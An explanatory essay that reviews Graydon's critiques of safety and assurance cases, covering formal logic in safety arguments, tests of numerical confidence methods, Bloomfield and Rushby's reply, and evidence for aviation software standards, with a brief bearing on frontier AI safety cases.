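# Graydon's critiques of assurance cases and their bearing on AI safety cases

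## Safety cases and the limits of valid arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, together with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for reactors, railways, oil platforms and medical devices, and a regulator or customer reads the case before letting the system into service. The term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. The top claim of a safety case is the conclusion that its writers want to establish. Subclaims support it, and evidence such as test reports and analyses supports the subclaims. The assurance argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the top claim.

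Take a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. A toy safety case for it could read:

- Top claim: the pump poses no unacceptable risk of overdose on a general hospital ward.
- Subclaim A: the software keeps the flow at or below the rate that the nurse sets. Evidence: a report on 2,000 test runs, none of which went over the rate.
- Subclaim B: if the software fails, a mechanical valve shuts the line in time. Evidence: bench tests of the valve with the software switched off.

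Real cases run to thousands of pages. Some are plain prose, but many use Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram in which arrows connect boxes containing claims and evidence. The notation has rules about what may connect to what, but its meaning remains largely informal, as *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out. People also read a safety case long after approval. For example, an engineer who wants to change the valve ten years later needs to know what depends on it.

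### Origins, and Graydon's question

Safety cases come from British workplace regulation. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens concluded that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that the law should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, report the committee's complaints that prescriptive rules encouraged firms to comply without thinking and were often out of date almost as soon as they took effect. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and railways later adopted them too. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, according to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation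 of Assurance Cases*. This before-and-after figure cannot separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of other changes offshore after the disaster.

New defence, nuclear and rail systems in the UK need a safety case before approval. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that proponents have justified this requirement with theory and with plausible, common-sense arguments. Aviation also uses the method, and *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach* describes safety cases for real drone flights in NASA projects. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to propose and write safety cases too.

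Patrick Graydon, of NASA's Langley Research Center, asks whether anyone has shown that the methods for building and judging safety arguments work. He argues that putting an argument into formal logic can make it valid but cannot make up for poor evidence. He and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating numerical confidence in a safety case, and they criticize such techniques as unvalidated. They also observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that industries rely on standards for safety-critical software with little knowledge of whether those standards work.

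The criticism of formal logic dates from 2015. Formal logic looks like an obvious improvement on prose: if symbols stood for the claims, and rules of deduction linked them, a computer could check a safety case the way it checks a mathematical proof. Researchers have floated the idea since at least 1992. Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, asked what these proposals promised and what evidence stood behind them. (Graydon wrote the paper at Mälardalen University in Sweden and had joined Langley by the time it appeared.)

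Graydon searched four digital libraries for two phrases, "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument". Where a search returned very many results, Graydon looked at only the first sixty; Springer Link alone returned 40,283 for the security phrase. Graydon selected 72 papers by title and abstract, then narrowed these to twenty after reading the full texts. For each, Graydon recorded what the authors wanted to formalise, whether the formal version would replace the prose or accompany it, which benefits and drawbacks they mentioned, and what evidence they gave for them.

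Eleven of the twenty papers proposed turning some or all of an argument's content into symbolic, deductive logic. Four proposed formalising only the grammar of the diagrams, so that software could catch errors such as a badly filled-in template. Six papers stated or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion, but none of the six gave substantial evidence for this. Graydon also found no substantial evidence in any of the twenty for the existence of the problem that formalisation would solve. One paper cited a case study for its claim that formal and informal arguments help domain experts, but Graydon found that the description gave too little detail to assess. One person selected and read all the papers, so the review may have missed a good study. The twenty papers also contain fewer than twenty separate proposals, because many report ideas that their authors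 had put forward in another of the selected papers.

### What a proof checker can catch

A formal fallacy is an error in the form of an argument, so it is still visible when letters replace all the terms. One example is "If the valve is stuck, the alarm sounds; the alarm is sounding; so the valve is stuck." Circular arguments and contradictory premises are also formal fallacies. One textbook that Graydon cites lists eight formal fallacies, and software can find them once someone has translated the argument faithfully into symbols.

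Informal fallacies depend on what the words mean. Graydon illustrates this with three lines of Prolog, a programming language for logical inference. The first two state that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are adjacent to rivers. The third is a rule that if X is a kind of Z, and Z is adjacent to Y, then X is adjacent to Y. Prolog derives from these that Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. The deduction is valid, but "bank" means a financial institution in the first line and the side of a river in the second, and nothing in the symbols shows the difference.

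One of the twenty papers did try to show that formalisation was needed. It cited a 2006 study in which Greenwell and colleagues reviewed three industrial safety arguments and found fallacies in all of them. Graydon re-examined the study's counts to see which kind of error occurs in practice.

| Fallacy in the three arguments | Instances | Why a proof checker would not remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The writer can assert a rule that links an unsuitable premise to the claim |
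| Fallacious use of language | 10 | Ambiguous words still tie the symbols to the real world |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | Deciding which evidence is key takes knowledge of the system |
| Red herring | 5 | The writer can assert a rule that makes an irrelevant premise count |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The symbols do not show whether a list of cases is complete |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The checker blocks a bad deduction but accepts a bad rule |
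| Fallacy of composition | 2 | The symbols do not show how real components interact |

None of the seven kinds of fallacy is strictly formal, which weakens the study as evidence for proof checking. But the study covered only three arguments, and it relied on human reviewers to find the fallacies. If reviewers tend to overlook formal fallacies, the count of these will be too low, and Graydon grants that nobody knows how good reviewers are at spotting them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which catalogues defeaters (doubts that would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference), still builds on Greenwell's categories and describes logical fallacies as subtle and hard to identify. One of its examples is the circular argument, which a proof checker could catch.

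### Valid arguments from the wrong tests

A step in an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In the pump case, let S stand for the top claim and add the rule "if A and B, then S". S follows from A, B and the rule, so the step is valid, and a proof checker will confirm this.

The manufacturer infers A from the test result T, that none of 2,000 runs went over the rate, by adding a second rule, "if T, then A". T is true. But if the engineers ran every test with water, at room temperature, on a fresh battery, while the wards use thicker drugs and worn batteries, A could still be false, because a pump that stayed within the rate in the laboratory may exceed it on the ward. If it does, the second rule is a false premise and the argument is unsound, but every step from T to A to S is still valid, so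 the checker passes it. Even if the pump stays within the rate on the ward, the tests are not a good reason to believe the rule.

Graydon gives the example of a formal rule stating that if engineers have reviewed the code and the unit tests have passed, the program meets its deadlines. A proof checker will accept proofs that use this rule, so any objection to it has to come from someone who knows what unit tests measure.

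The engineers' case from the 2,000 clean runs is an argument from absence, because they looked for an overdose and did not find one. Graydon gives the example of a householder who looks in the garage, sees no car and concludes that there is none. Her reasoning closely resembles the fallacy of arguing from ignorance, but it is good to the degree that her search was adequate.

Making every step deductive does not remove the difficulty, because it moves the doubt from the inference into a premise. Most safety arguments contain a step like "the engineers identified hazards adequately and have every identified hazard under control, so every hazard is under control." This step is inductive, meaning the premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, and an accident from a hazard nobody thought of would refute the conclusion. Changing the first premise to "the engineers have identified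 all the hazards" makes the conclusion follow with certainty, but nobody knows any more about the hazards than before. The top step of the pump argument has the same weakness, since a nurse who types in ten times the dose makes S false while A and B stay true.

Logic also doesn't determine how far the manufacturer should break down the argument. The safety case could just cite the test report, or it could also argue that the test fluid resembles the drugs. In a paper on how safety arguments cite evidence, Graydon and Holloway observe that further argument could replace any item of evidence, and that the standard models of informal argument give no clear guidance on when to stop.

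### Rushby's case for formal logic

Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, has made the best case on the other side, and it does not assume that logic can repair bad evidence. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) proposes that software check the logic so that scarce experts can spend their time on the parts that need judgement. Rushby doubts that a reviewer of a very large safety case would notice a slight change that made it unsound, and reports that theorem provers had repeatedly found flaws in arguments that had seemed to Rushby either obvious or beyond question. *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013) also cites the Greenwell study, but in support of the opposite conclusion. It stresses that the two reviewers of each case differed considerably in the flaws they found, which suggests that human review is not very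 reliable.

The 2013 paper works through a short prose argument that a control system is safe because its designers have dealt with three hazards and developed the software to suitable "integrity levels", which are grades of rigour. When Rushby began translating the argument into the language of a proof checker, the paragraph on integrity levels connected poorly with the rest. Presumably the failure estimates for two of the hazards had assumed reliable software, and the integrity levels were meant to support that assumption, but the argument left out this link. Rushby then imagines reviewers who worry that two hazards might occur together. The developers add the joint hazard, with a premise that handling each hazard separately also handles the pair. Rushby attaches a switch to this premise, p, so that it becomes "unless d, p", where d stands for a defeater. When the reviewers turn d on, the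 proof of safety fails, which shows them that the top claim depends on that premise.

In the pump example, making the step from T to A deductive requires adding a side-claim that the test conditions represent the ward. A side-claim is a condition that must hold for the step to be valid. Once it is written down, a reviewer can ask for the evidence. Rushby would go further and require every step between claims to be deductive, because there is no agreed criterion for judging an inductive step. All the uncertainty would then be at the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports the lowest subclaims. Rushby calls this proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice.

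Work on a real system has since given the idea some support, and much better support than a toy example would. Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers*, built a machine-checked safety argument for a neutron therapy machine in clinical use. The checking revealed assumptions missing from their informal diagrams, such as that the machine's internal network never drops a message, and the project found safety-critical flaws in a pre-release version of the control software. But they also built special tools to analyse the software, and no second team reviewed an informal argument for comparison, so the study does not show how much the formal argument contributed. People still had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

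Graydon objects to having reviewers check only the evidence while a machine checks the logic. Suppose a formal premise gives a program's running time, and the engineers measured that time on the false assumption that nothing interrupts the program. Whether this matters depends on how the rest of the argument uses the number, so a reviewer who sees only the evidence may miss the problem. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors also use these documents, and many of them never learned symbolic logic. If their misunderstandings cause more safety errors than the checker finds, formalisation makes the system less safe. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), who favour machine-checked assurance cases, accept that the cases are mainly for people to read.

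On the unrepresentative tests, I think the dispute comes down to what people do when they formalise.

Rushby's method exposes the flaw if translating the argument into logic forces the manufacturer to write the side-claim about test conditions. But if the manufacturer just asserts "if T, then A", the proof succeeds and the flaw stays hidden. Symbols may also be unnecessary, since a prose template with a blank for "conditions under which this step holds" might prompt the manufacturer to write the same claim.

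Both sides want experiments. Rushby ends the 2010 paper by calling them the most important task for the future, and Graydon credits Rushby as the only author in the survey to admit candidly that the benefit is a hypothesis. Graydon sketches five studies with volunteers:

- One group reviews an argument for informal fallacies only and another for both kinds. The experimenters compare the time taken and count the formal fallacies that people miss.
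- Volunteers translate an informal argument into logic, and the experimenters time them, allowing for practice and prior expertise.
- Readers from the professions that use safety cases work with a formal or an informal version of the same argument, and the experimenters measure speed and comprehension.
- Volunteers fill in argument templates with or without a checking tool, and the experimenters compare the defects.
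- Assessors judge whether evidence is sufficient, with and without formalisation. The right answer is usually unknown, so the measure is how far the assessors agree.

*Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of argument patterns, cites Rushby and Graydon on opposite sides of the debate over whether formalism raises confidence, and calls the answer unclear. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for a method Rushby helped develop, announces a plan to evaluate that method along the lines Graydon suggested. Proposals to formalise assurance cases have continued. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), for example, cites Graydon's survey and uses language models to write assurance cases from formalised patterns.

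Two studies would help greatly to decide the matter. The first would use a proof checker to count formal fallacies in a decent sample of real safety cases, so that the count does not depend on what reviewers notice. The second would be a trial with planted flaws, including unrepresentative tests. Some reviewers would get ordinary prose, some a formal version with tool support, and some prose that states every side-claim. None of Graydon's five designs includes that last group, and without it, reviewers might do better with the formal version only because its assumptions are explicit.

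## The test of twelve methods for calculating confidence

A regulator who reads a safety case has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed answering that question by calculating confidence, which is how strongly the argument and evidence justify believing a claim. An analyst assigns numbers to the evidence, then uses formulas to work up through the subclaims and calculate confidence in the top claim, which some methods express as a probability. Graydon and Holloway collected fifteen papers describing twelve methods for calculating confidence for their 2016 NASA report, which became a journal article in 2017.

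Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, in which arrows link each uncertain fact to the facts it depends on. A table or formula gives the probability of each fact for every combination of values those other facts can take. Six methods use Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative, which divides belief between a claim and its negation and can leave some belief uncommitted to represent uncertainty. The last method takes weighted averages of scores on a five-point scale.

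Graydon and Holloway ask whether an ordinary safety engineer using one of these methods would get a figure good enough to decide whether a system should go into service. They do not say that the underlying theories are mathematically wrong. Most of the papers present the calculation as an aid to that decision, but few specify how high the figure must be. The usual evidence that a method works is a single worked example with a plausible answer.

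They first tried to reproduce the worked examples and succeeded for ten of the twelve methods, sometimes only roughly. One method depended on functions that its authors had not published, so they used the authors' software. For another, they recovered the settings by trial and error. They then altered the examples and looked for absurd results, keeping the original weights and rules where they could so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the method. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was not a suitable basis for a counterexample.

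A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not that engineers would do better without it. Graydon and Holloway accept this. They reply that only experiments or historical studies could show that an imperfect method is still the best available, and that its proponents must provide this evidence.

### One bad proof among twenty-one hazards

Ayoub and colleagues proposed a method in 2013 in which the analyst gives each item of evidence one score for sufficiency and another for insufficiency. The uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the two scores. When an argument addresses hazards one by one, the method averages the scores.

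Graydon and Holloway imagine a system with twenty-one hazards. Formal proofs show that the design eliminates the first twenty, and each proof has a sufficiency of 0.8. The evidence on the last hazard comes to 0.815. The average is 0.801. Now suppose that someone typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so that the proof does not show what it should, and the analyst lowers its sufficiency to 0.05. The average becomes

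(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765.

Ayoub and colleagues give no exact rule for accepting an argument, but they reject any argument whose uncertainty is very high relative to its sufficiency. In this example the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the argument passes even though the evidence on one hazard is worthless. Five other methods also let good evidence on one point mask bad evidence on another. One of them still assigns 97% of the belief to "very high confidence" in the system's safety when confidence that it meets one of its four safety requirements is very low.

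The number of hazards in a system depends partly on how the analyst divides up its dangerous states. In the second part of the same example, Graydon and Holloway therefore merge the first nineteen hazards into one without changing the system or the evidence. They report that sufficiency falls from 0.765 to 0.079 and uncertainty rises to 0.868, which makes an acceptable argument unacceptable.

The figure of 0.079 is an arithmetic slip. Three hazards remain after the merger, and their scores add up to 1.665, but the printed result divides this by 21 instead of 3. The method's own formula gives a sufficiency of 0.555, an insufficiency of 0.370 and an uncertainty of 0.075. An arbitrary choice still moves the score by a fifth of the scale, so the objection holds in a weaker form. But the argument still passes the test that compares uncertainty with sufficiency, even though one hazard in three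 now lacks good evidence, which is a different problem for the method.

Multiplying confidence levels instead of averaging them causes the opposite problem. If twenty subclaims each deserve 95% confidence, multiplying gives 36%. Cyra and Górski's method multiplies beliefs for some kinds of argument, and Graydon and Holloway tried it on a system with twenty hazards. They assumed certainty that the engineers had controlled four of the hazards, very high confidence for thirteen and high confidence for three. The method returned very low confidence that the system was safe. It gave the same rating when nineteen hazards were certainly under control and there was almost no evidence that the twentieth was, so a threshold that rejected the second system would also reject the first.

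### A hazard list that nobody believes

Another counterexample concerns a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues for inferring "system S is safe" from "hazards A and B have been eliminated". In the original example, the analyst is 90% sure of the premise and 85% sure that the list of hazards is complete, and the network gives 89.46% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway change only the analyst's confidence that the list is complete. When they raise it to 99.9%, confidence in safety is 89.996%. When they lower it to 0.1%, so that the analyst is almost certain the list is incomplete, confidence in safety is still 86.404%.

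The cause is one table in the network. If the list is incomplete and the engineers could have obtained the missing information, the table still gives an 80% chance that the premises are adequate. If they could not have obtained it, the table gives 100%. An incomplete list can therefore never push confidence below 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The printed results fit a 20% chance that the information was obtainable:

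0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.999) = 0.864.

The report's appendix lists that chance as 85%, which would lower confidence to about 75% instead of 86%. Even 75% is far too much confidence in a system whose hazard analysis the analyst completely distrusts.

Zhao and colleagues call the table "very arbitrary" and say that experts should discuss it in practice. A defender of the method could therefore blame the table. But the method would still depend on experts choosing such numbers well, and Graydon and Holloway found no substantial evidence in any of the fifteen papers that experts can do so.

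Some of the failures have little to do with arithmetic. In one method, the analyst fills in a questionnaire about the log in which engineers record hazards. The questionnaire asks whether someone other than the log's author verified it, whether there are attendance records, and whether there is information on the staff's competency. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers who are known to be incompetent, but who work independently and have attendance records. Their long record of incompetence counts as information on their competency, so the analyst can confidently answer yes to every question, and the method assigns the log very high confidence.

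### The experiment, the survey and three proposed tests

Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical support. For one of them, Cyra and Górski ran an experiment with 31 master's students, split into three groups for three kinds of argument. Each student received five simple arguments whose premises were already rated, and rated the conclusions on a verbal scale. The method agreed with the students about as closely as the students agreed with themselves when they rated the same conclusion twice. The students' two answers typically differed by between 0.62 and 1.03 steps on the scale, depending on the kind of argument and the rating, and the method's answers differed from the students' by between 0.66 and 1.10 steps.

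Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but the researchers had used the same answers to set the method's parameters, and the papers report no check on fresh data. The bigger problem is that the experiment measures agreement with students. If people tend to misjudge such arguments, a method that closely matches their answers will produce the same errors.

In the other study, Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts, then surveyed them on whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Thirteen agreed, four of them strongly, and eight were neutral. The experts may have wanted to please the presenters, and the papers describe no precautions against this. The experts also had no data on the method's accuracy. Their answers are some evidence that engineers would be willing to try the method, but very little evidence that it works.

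Graydon and Holloway propose three kinds of test. The first is repeatability. If suitable people apply a method to the same argument and get very different results, the method isn't measuring confidence. Passing this test would not prove much, because a method that always gave a result of "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. The second test compares different arguments for the same system. Any two engineers will write different safety cases, and if both cases are acceptable, they should get similar scores. The third is predictive power. With a large enough historical record, researchers could check whether systems that scored higher had fewer accidents and incidents.

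Only the third test compares the scores with what happened to real systems, and it is by far the hardest to run because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential. Developers may also repair or abandon systems that score badly, which would weaken the correlation even for a good method. The other two tests need only volunteers and a few sample arguments, so the lack of accident data does not justify skipping them.

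### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the fullest answer to the NASA report in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. They acknowledge that the study cast doubt on many proposals for calculating confidence. In their own method, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first judge whether the argument is logically sound. Every step must be deductive, with its side-claims written out, and the evidence must be strong enough that no credible new information would change the decision. Reviewers also look for defeaters, and each one must be answered or accepted as a negligible risk. The method assigns a probability only to cases that pass these checks.

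Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, argue that this order resolves the counterexamples. In the case of the bad proof for hazard 20, reviewers would not accept the claim that the design eliminates that hazard, so the claims above it would lose their support and the assessment would stop before anyone calculated an average. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their own formulas are also not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, so the protection comes from the earlier check.

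They treat the distrusted hazard list the same way. The list's completeness becomes a side-claim, and if almost nobody believes it, the argument is unsound. If someone insisted on a number, their method would multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim, giving 76.5% for the original example (0.9 × 0.85) and almost zero for the pessimistic one. They quote the pessimistic input as 0.01%, but the main text and Appendix L of the NASA report both give 0.1%. The slip doesn't affect their point, since the result is below 0.1% either way.

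The reply also withdraws two of their older formulas from general use. One multiplied the confidence in the subclaims. The other added up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Both gave lower and lower figures further up the argument, almost regardless of what the argument said. The new method asks how the subclaims are related and picks a formula to suit. For three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, the old and new rules give:

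| Rule | Where it fits | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Add the doubts | Nothing is known about how the subclaims depend on each other | 55% |
| Multiply the confidences | The subclaims are independent and all have to hold | 61.2% |
| Average the confidences | Each subclaim covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | 85% |
| Take the highest confidence | One subclaim covers everything that the others cover | 90% |
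| Multiply the doubts | The subclaims support the same conclusion in independent ways | 99.7% |

The same three inputs can give anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on which row the analyst chooses. Choosing the right row requires a judgement about the system, and two analysts could choose differently. A repeatability test would show how often analysts disagree.

The new rules can also produce an odd result. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate analysis. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, the confidence that the two sources are independent, and get 89.5%. They take this to show that a second source adds little when its independence is doubtful. But 89.5% is lower than the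 95% from testing alone, so the engineers would get a higher figure by discarding the analysis. By the rule in the fourth row, even two completely dependent sources should give 95%. The logical check would not catch this, because nothing in the argument has to be false.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the arbitrary division of hazards with two subclaims, whose confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the first subclaim with ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived because a good argument divides naturally and because smaller subclaims would deserve less confidence. If engineers split one test campaign into ten, for instance, each part would be weaker evidence than the whole.

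This works for test campaigns but less well for hazards. Splitting one hazard into ten need not weaken the evidence about any of them, since a single proof may cover them all. The weighted version of their averaging rule handles this better. If the ten pieces split the original subclaim's weight equally, at 5% each, the result stays at 72.5%. The same change keeps Ayoub and colleagues' score at 0.765 after the merger. Graydon and Holloway had considered blaming the equal weights, but objected that the papers gave no guidance on choosing others. Bloomfield and Rushby say that each weight should represent that part's share of the total concern or risk, but assessors still have to estimate the weights.

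So the reply mostly succeeds against the counterexamples, at least when reviewers already know which evidence is bad. But it relies on people to decide which claims are true, and Bloomfield and Rushby give no measurements of how well reviewers do this. If nobody notices the wrong premises in the theorem prover, the claim about hazard 20 passes the logical check and also gets a high score.

The reply doesn't meet the demand for experiments. Bloomfield and Rushby report none of the three tests, although the 2020 manifesto for Assurance 2.0 had announced a plan for an evaluation. They discuss studies in which practitioners doubted quantitative methods, and say they "hope" that the simplicity and limited role of their own will allay those doubts. The limited role counts in their favour. They use the numbers to compare arguments and decide where extra effort is worthwhile, but base the decision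 to accept a system mainly on the logic and the defeaters. This use is more modest than the one criticised in the NASA report, but it still needs evidence, because a ranking of arguments is only useful if the higher-ranked ones are better supported. Before the reply appeared, Bloomfield and Rushby had said they expected Assurance 2.0 to escape the critique, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives this expectation as an important reason for choosing the method.

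### What practitioners use

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, with an average of 16 years' experience in the field. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, one had a positive opinion, two had no opinion, and three gave unclear answers. All 19 relied on some form of review, and 12 had used defeaters.

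Several of the practitioners' complaints match those in the NASA report. They did not know whether the methods worked or where the input numbers should come from, and ten of them said the result was hard to interpret. Diemert and colleagues ask what anyone should do with a confidence of 0.82, and whether raising it to 0.87 would be enough to deploy the system. Some participants thought a baseless number was worse than none, because people outside the field might trust it. The one favourable participant had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful answers when they had an initial estimate to react to.

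These interviews are better evidence of whether practitioners use quantitative methods than of whether the methods are accurate. Only two of the 19 interviewees had used one on a real system, and eleven of the thirteen critics knew of such methods but had never applied them. The researchers also recruited through their own professional networks. The disapproval of thirteen practitioners cannot show that such methods fail, just as the approval of 21 experts could not show that Nair and colleagues' method works.

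Thirteen participants mentioned extra work as a barrier to at least one method of assessing confidence. The NASA report had raised the same concern about the calculations. Zhao and colleagues' method needs nine probabilities and a table for every step of reasoning, and a full-sized argument may have thousands of steps. Diemert and Weber (2026) have since modelled how the effort grows with the size of the argument, in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. They compared a Bayesian method, a Dempster–Shafer method and Certus, and found that Certus takes the least effort on average but has the most complex worst case. Their analysis can help an engineer estimate the effort a method will take, but it does not test whether the method's answers are right.

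Papers that propose new methods still tend to illustrate them without testing them. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* demonstrates its calculations on a simple example. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, cite the NASA critique and drop the numbers. They mark each claim as true, false or uncertain, and any uncertain claim that remains makes the top claim uncertain, so strong evidence about nineteen hazards could not mask doubtful evidence about a twentieth. They demonstrate the method on a tool that uses machine learning to find cracks in photographs, and say that they have yet to test it on real cases.

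## Autonomous aircraft and the evidence that standards work

Developers of software for aircraft and cars routinely argue that a program is fit for use because they followed a standard. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway object that a regulator who approves software because it conforms to an untested standard is running an experiment, since people find out only later whether the system was safe. The experiment is unplanned if nobody collects the data that would show whether the standard helped.

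Their main example is DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the aviation software standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts conformance with it as a way to show that airborne software complies with airworthiness rules. Its five levels depend on the worst effect a software malfunction could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software that could cause a catastrophe, and Level E has no objectives. Typical objectives are that developers have reviewed the requirements or that their tests have covered enough of the code. None of them directly measures how the software affects safety.

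Aviation software has an excellent safety record, and one researcher claimed that standards-based approaches had been proven to lower accident rates dramatically. Graydon and Holloway find this claim unconvincing. Developers' care might explain both why they follow the standard and why their software is safe. Several participants in a 2014 workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without any standard. No one has measured the correlation between following the standard and safety, which is difficult because serious accidents are rare, the standards have gone through several versions, and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others. Even a standard that worked well for older aircraft might work less well for more autonomous ones.

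### Four meanings of "works"

The workshop produced four accounts of what a working standard might do: limit the uncertainty about whether software is safe or correct; prevent the mistakes that cause the most harm; make developers more competent, or keep incompetent ones out of the industry; or give certifiers the leverage to demand a safer design. Graydon and Holloway consider limiting uncertainty the most relevant to deciding whether to put a system into service, but think too little is known to say whether any standard does this. On the last account, even a vaguely worded standard could work, provided the assessors were good at recognising unsafe systems.

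Software can also meet its requirements without being safe. A car radio that turns itself up at higher speeds needs a data link to the engine controls, and an attacker might use that link to reach the brakes even if the radio's code does exactly what its designers specified.

Graydon and Holloway discuss several kinds of study, including these:

| Study | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
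| Count the dangerous defects found after release in software built to different standards | Which standard goes with fewer defects | Firms guard their records and count defects differently |
| Compare faults in software built to stricter and looser levels of one standard | Whether the stricter levels go with fewer dangerous faults | The software may differ in other ways too |
| Ask assessors how they interpret the same requirement | Whether the standard means the same thing to everyone | Few may reply, and agreement does not prove efficacy |
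| Plant defects in code and count how many reviewers find | Whether a required technique works | Professionals are hard to recruit, and the samples have to be small |
| Check whether a known problem becomes rarer after a new edition addresses it | Whether the new requirement helped | The new edition may cause other problems |

Only the experiment with planted defects lets researchers control conditions well enough to establish a cause, but it tests one technique rather than the whole standard. Graydon and Holloway therefore want several kinds of evidence. To get it, they suggest that a trusted broker anonymise companies' data, employers lend staff as volunteers, and standards committees define what "works" means for their own standards.

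### The argument inside DO-178C

A standard is easier to test if its writers have recorded why each requirement should help. For DO-178C, they published only brief notes on some of their reasons. In 2012 the FAA and NASA agreed on a project, later named Explicate '78, to write out the standard's implicit argument as an assurance case. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) kept as close as they could to the text and refused to guess at reasons it did not give.

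For Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Its two main subclaims are that the software's high-level requirements properly refine the requirements the aircraft's designers assigned to it, and that the finished code properly implements those high-level requirements. Both subclaims are about correctness, so they support a claim about safety only if a separate safety process has already put everything safety needs into the requirements. If that process overlooked a hazard, developers could follow DO-178C perfectly and correctly implement a dangerous requirement. Holloway and Graydon doubt that the safety process and the software process can stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

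Holloway and Graydon also looked for a reason why each set of subclaims should be enough, and often found none. At Level D, developers must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and are traceable to their source. The only justification Holloway and Graydon could write for this step was that showing these things is sufficient for Level D. Level C adds three checks on the same requirements, and Level B adds another. The committee behind the standard had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on why, and even less on why an objective belonged at one level and not another.

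DO-178C may still work. Experts can agree on a good practice before they can explain it, and Holloway and Graydon found the main arguments generally adequate in the abstract. But the missing reasons make the standard hard to test piece by piece and risky to adapt. Graydon and Holloway had warned that engineers who don't know why a standard works may make a harmless-looking change that removes what kept people safe. Machine learning is a much bigger change. A neural network learns to recognise a runway from examples, so no line of code corresponds to the requirement to recognise one.

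### Comparing safety cases with their rivals

The same question applies to safety cases. Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, built on a review by Rinehart and colleagues that had collected seven broad claims, such as that assurance cases organise information better than conventional methods. Graydon turned such claims into narrower hypotheses. Habli and colleagues report the template, which states that a given form of argument produces more or better value of a particular kind, for a particular person, than an alternative does. One could use it to hypothesise that a diagram of the argument helps a regulator find more unsupported assumptions than a prose report does.

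Habli and colleagues agree that the evidence for safety cases is poor, but add that the same is true of most safety activities. They therefore think the key question is whether requiring safety cases is better than the alternatives, and if so where, when and how. This is a fair reply to anyone who would abandon safety cases for lack of evidence, because the regulator would have to require something else, such as a prescriptive standard, which may be no better tested. But the reply gives no reason to prefer safety cases. Graydon's template already includes a comparison with an alternative, so the two sides disagree little on this point.

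They disagree more about what to test. Habli and colleagues complain that the template leaves out the type of system and the setting in which people develop it, and that Graydon's many small hypotheses do not obviously fit together. They want theories of how a safety case changes what engineers do, so that researchers can look for the intermediate steps without waiting for accidents.

Habli and colleagues give the example of a study of three ways to justify airborne software: a safety case in diagram form, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers better understood how software failures contribute to hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues plausibly hypothesize that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little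 difference for conventional wheel-braking software on a piloted airliner, but would reduce safety events for autonomous taxiing software on an unmanned aircraft. They admit that the study would be expensive and that industry might not fund it. Case studies of real projects are more practical, although a study of one project cannot show what would have happened under a different method.

### A taxiing aircraft and a two-metre limit

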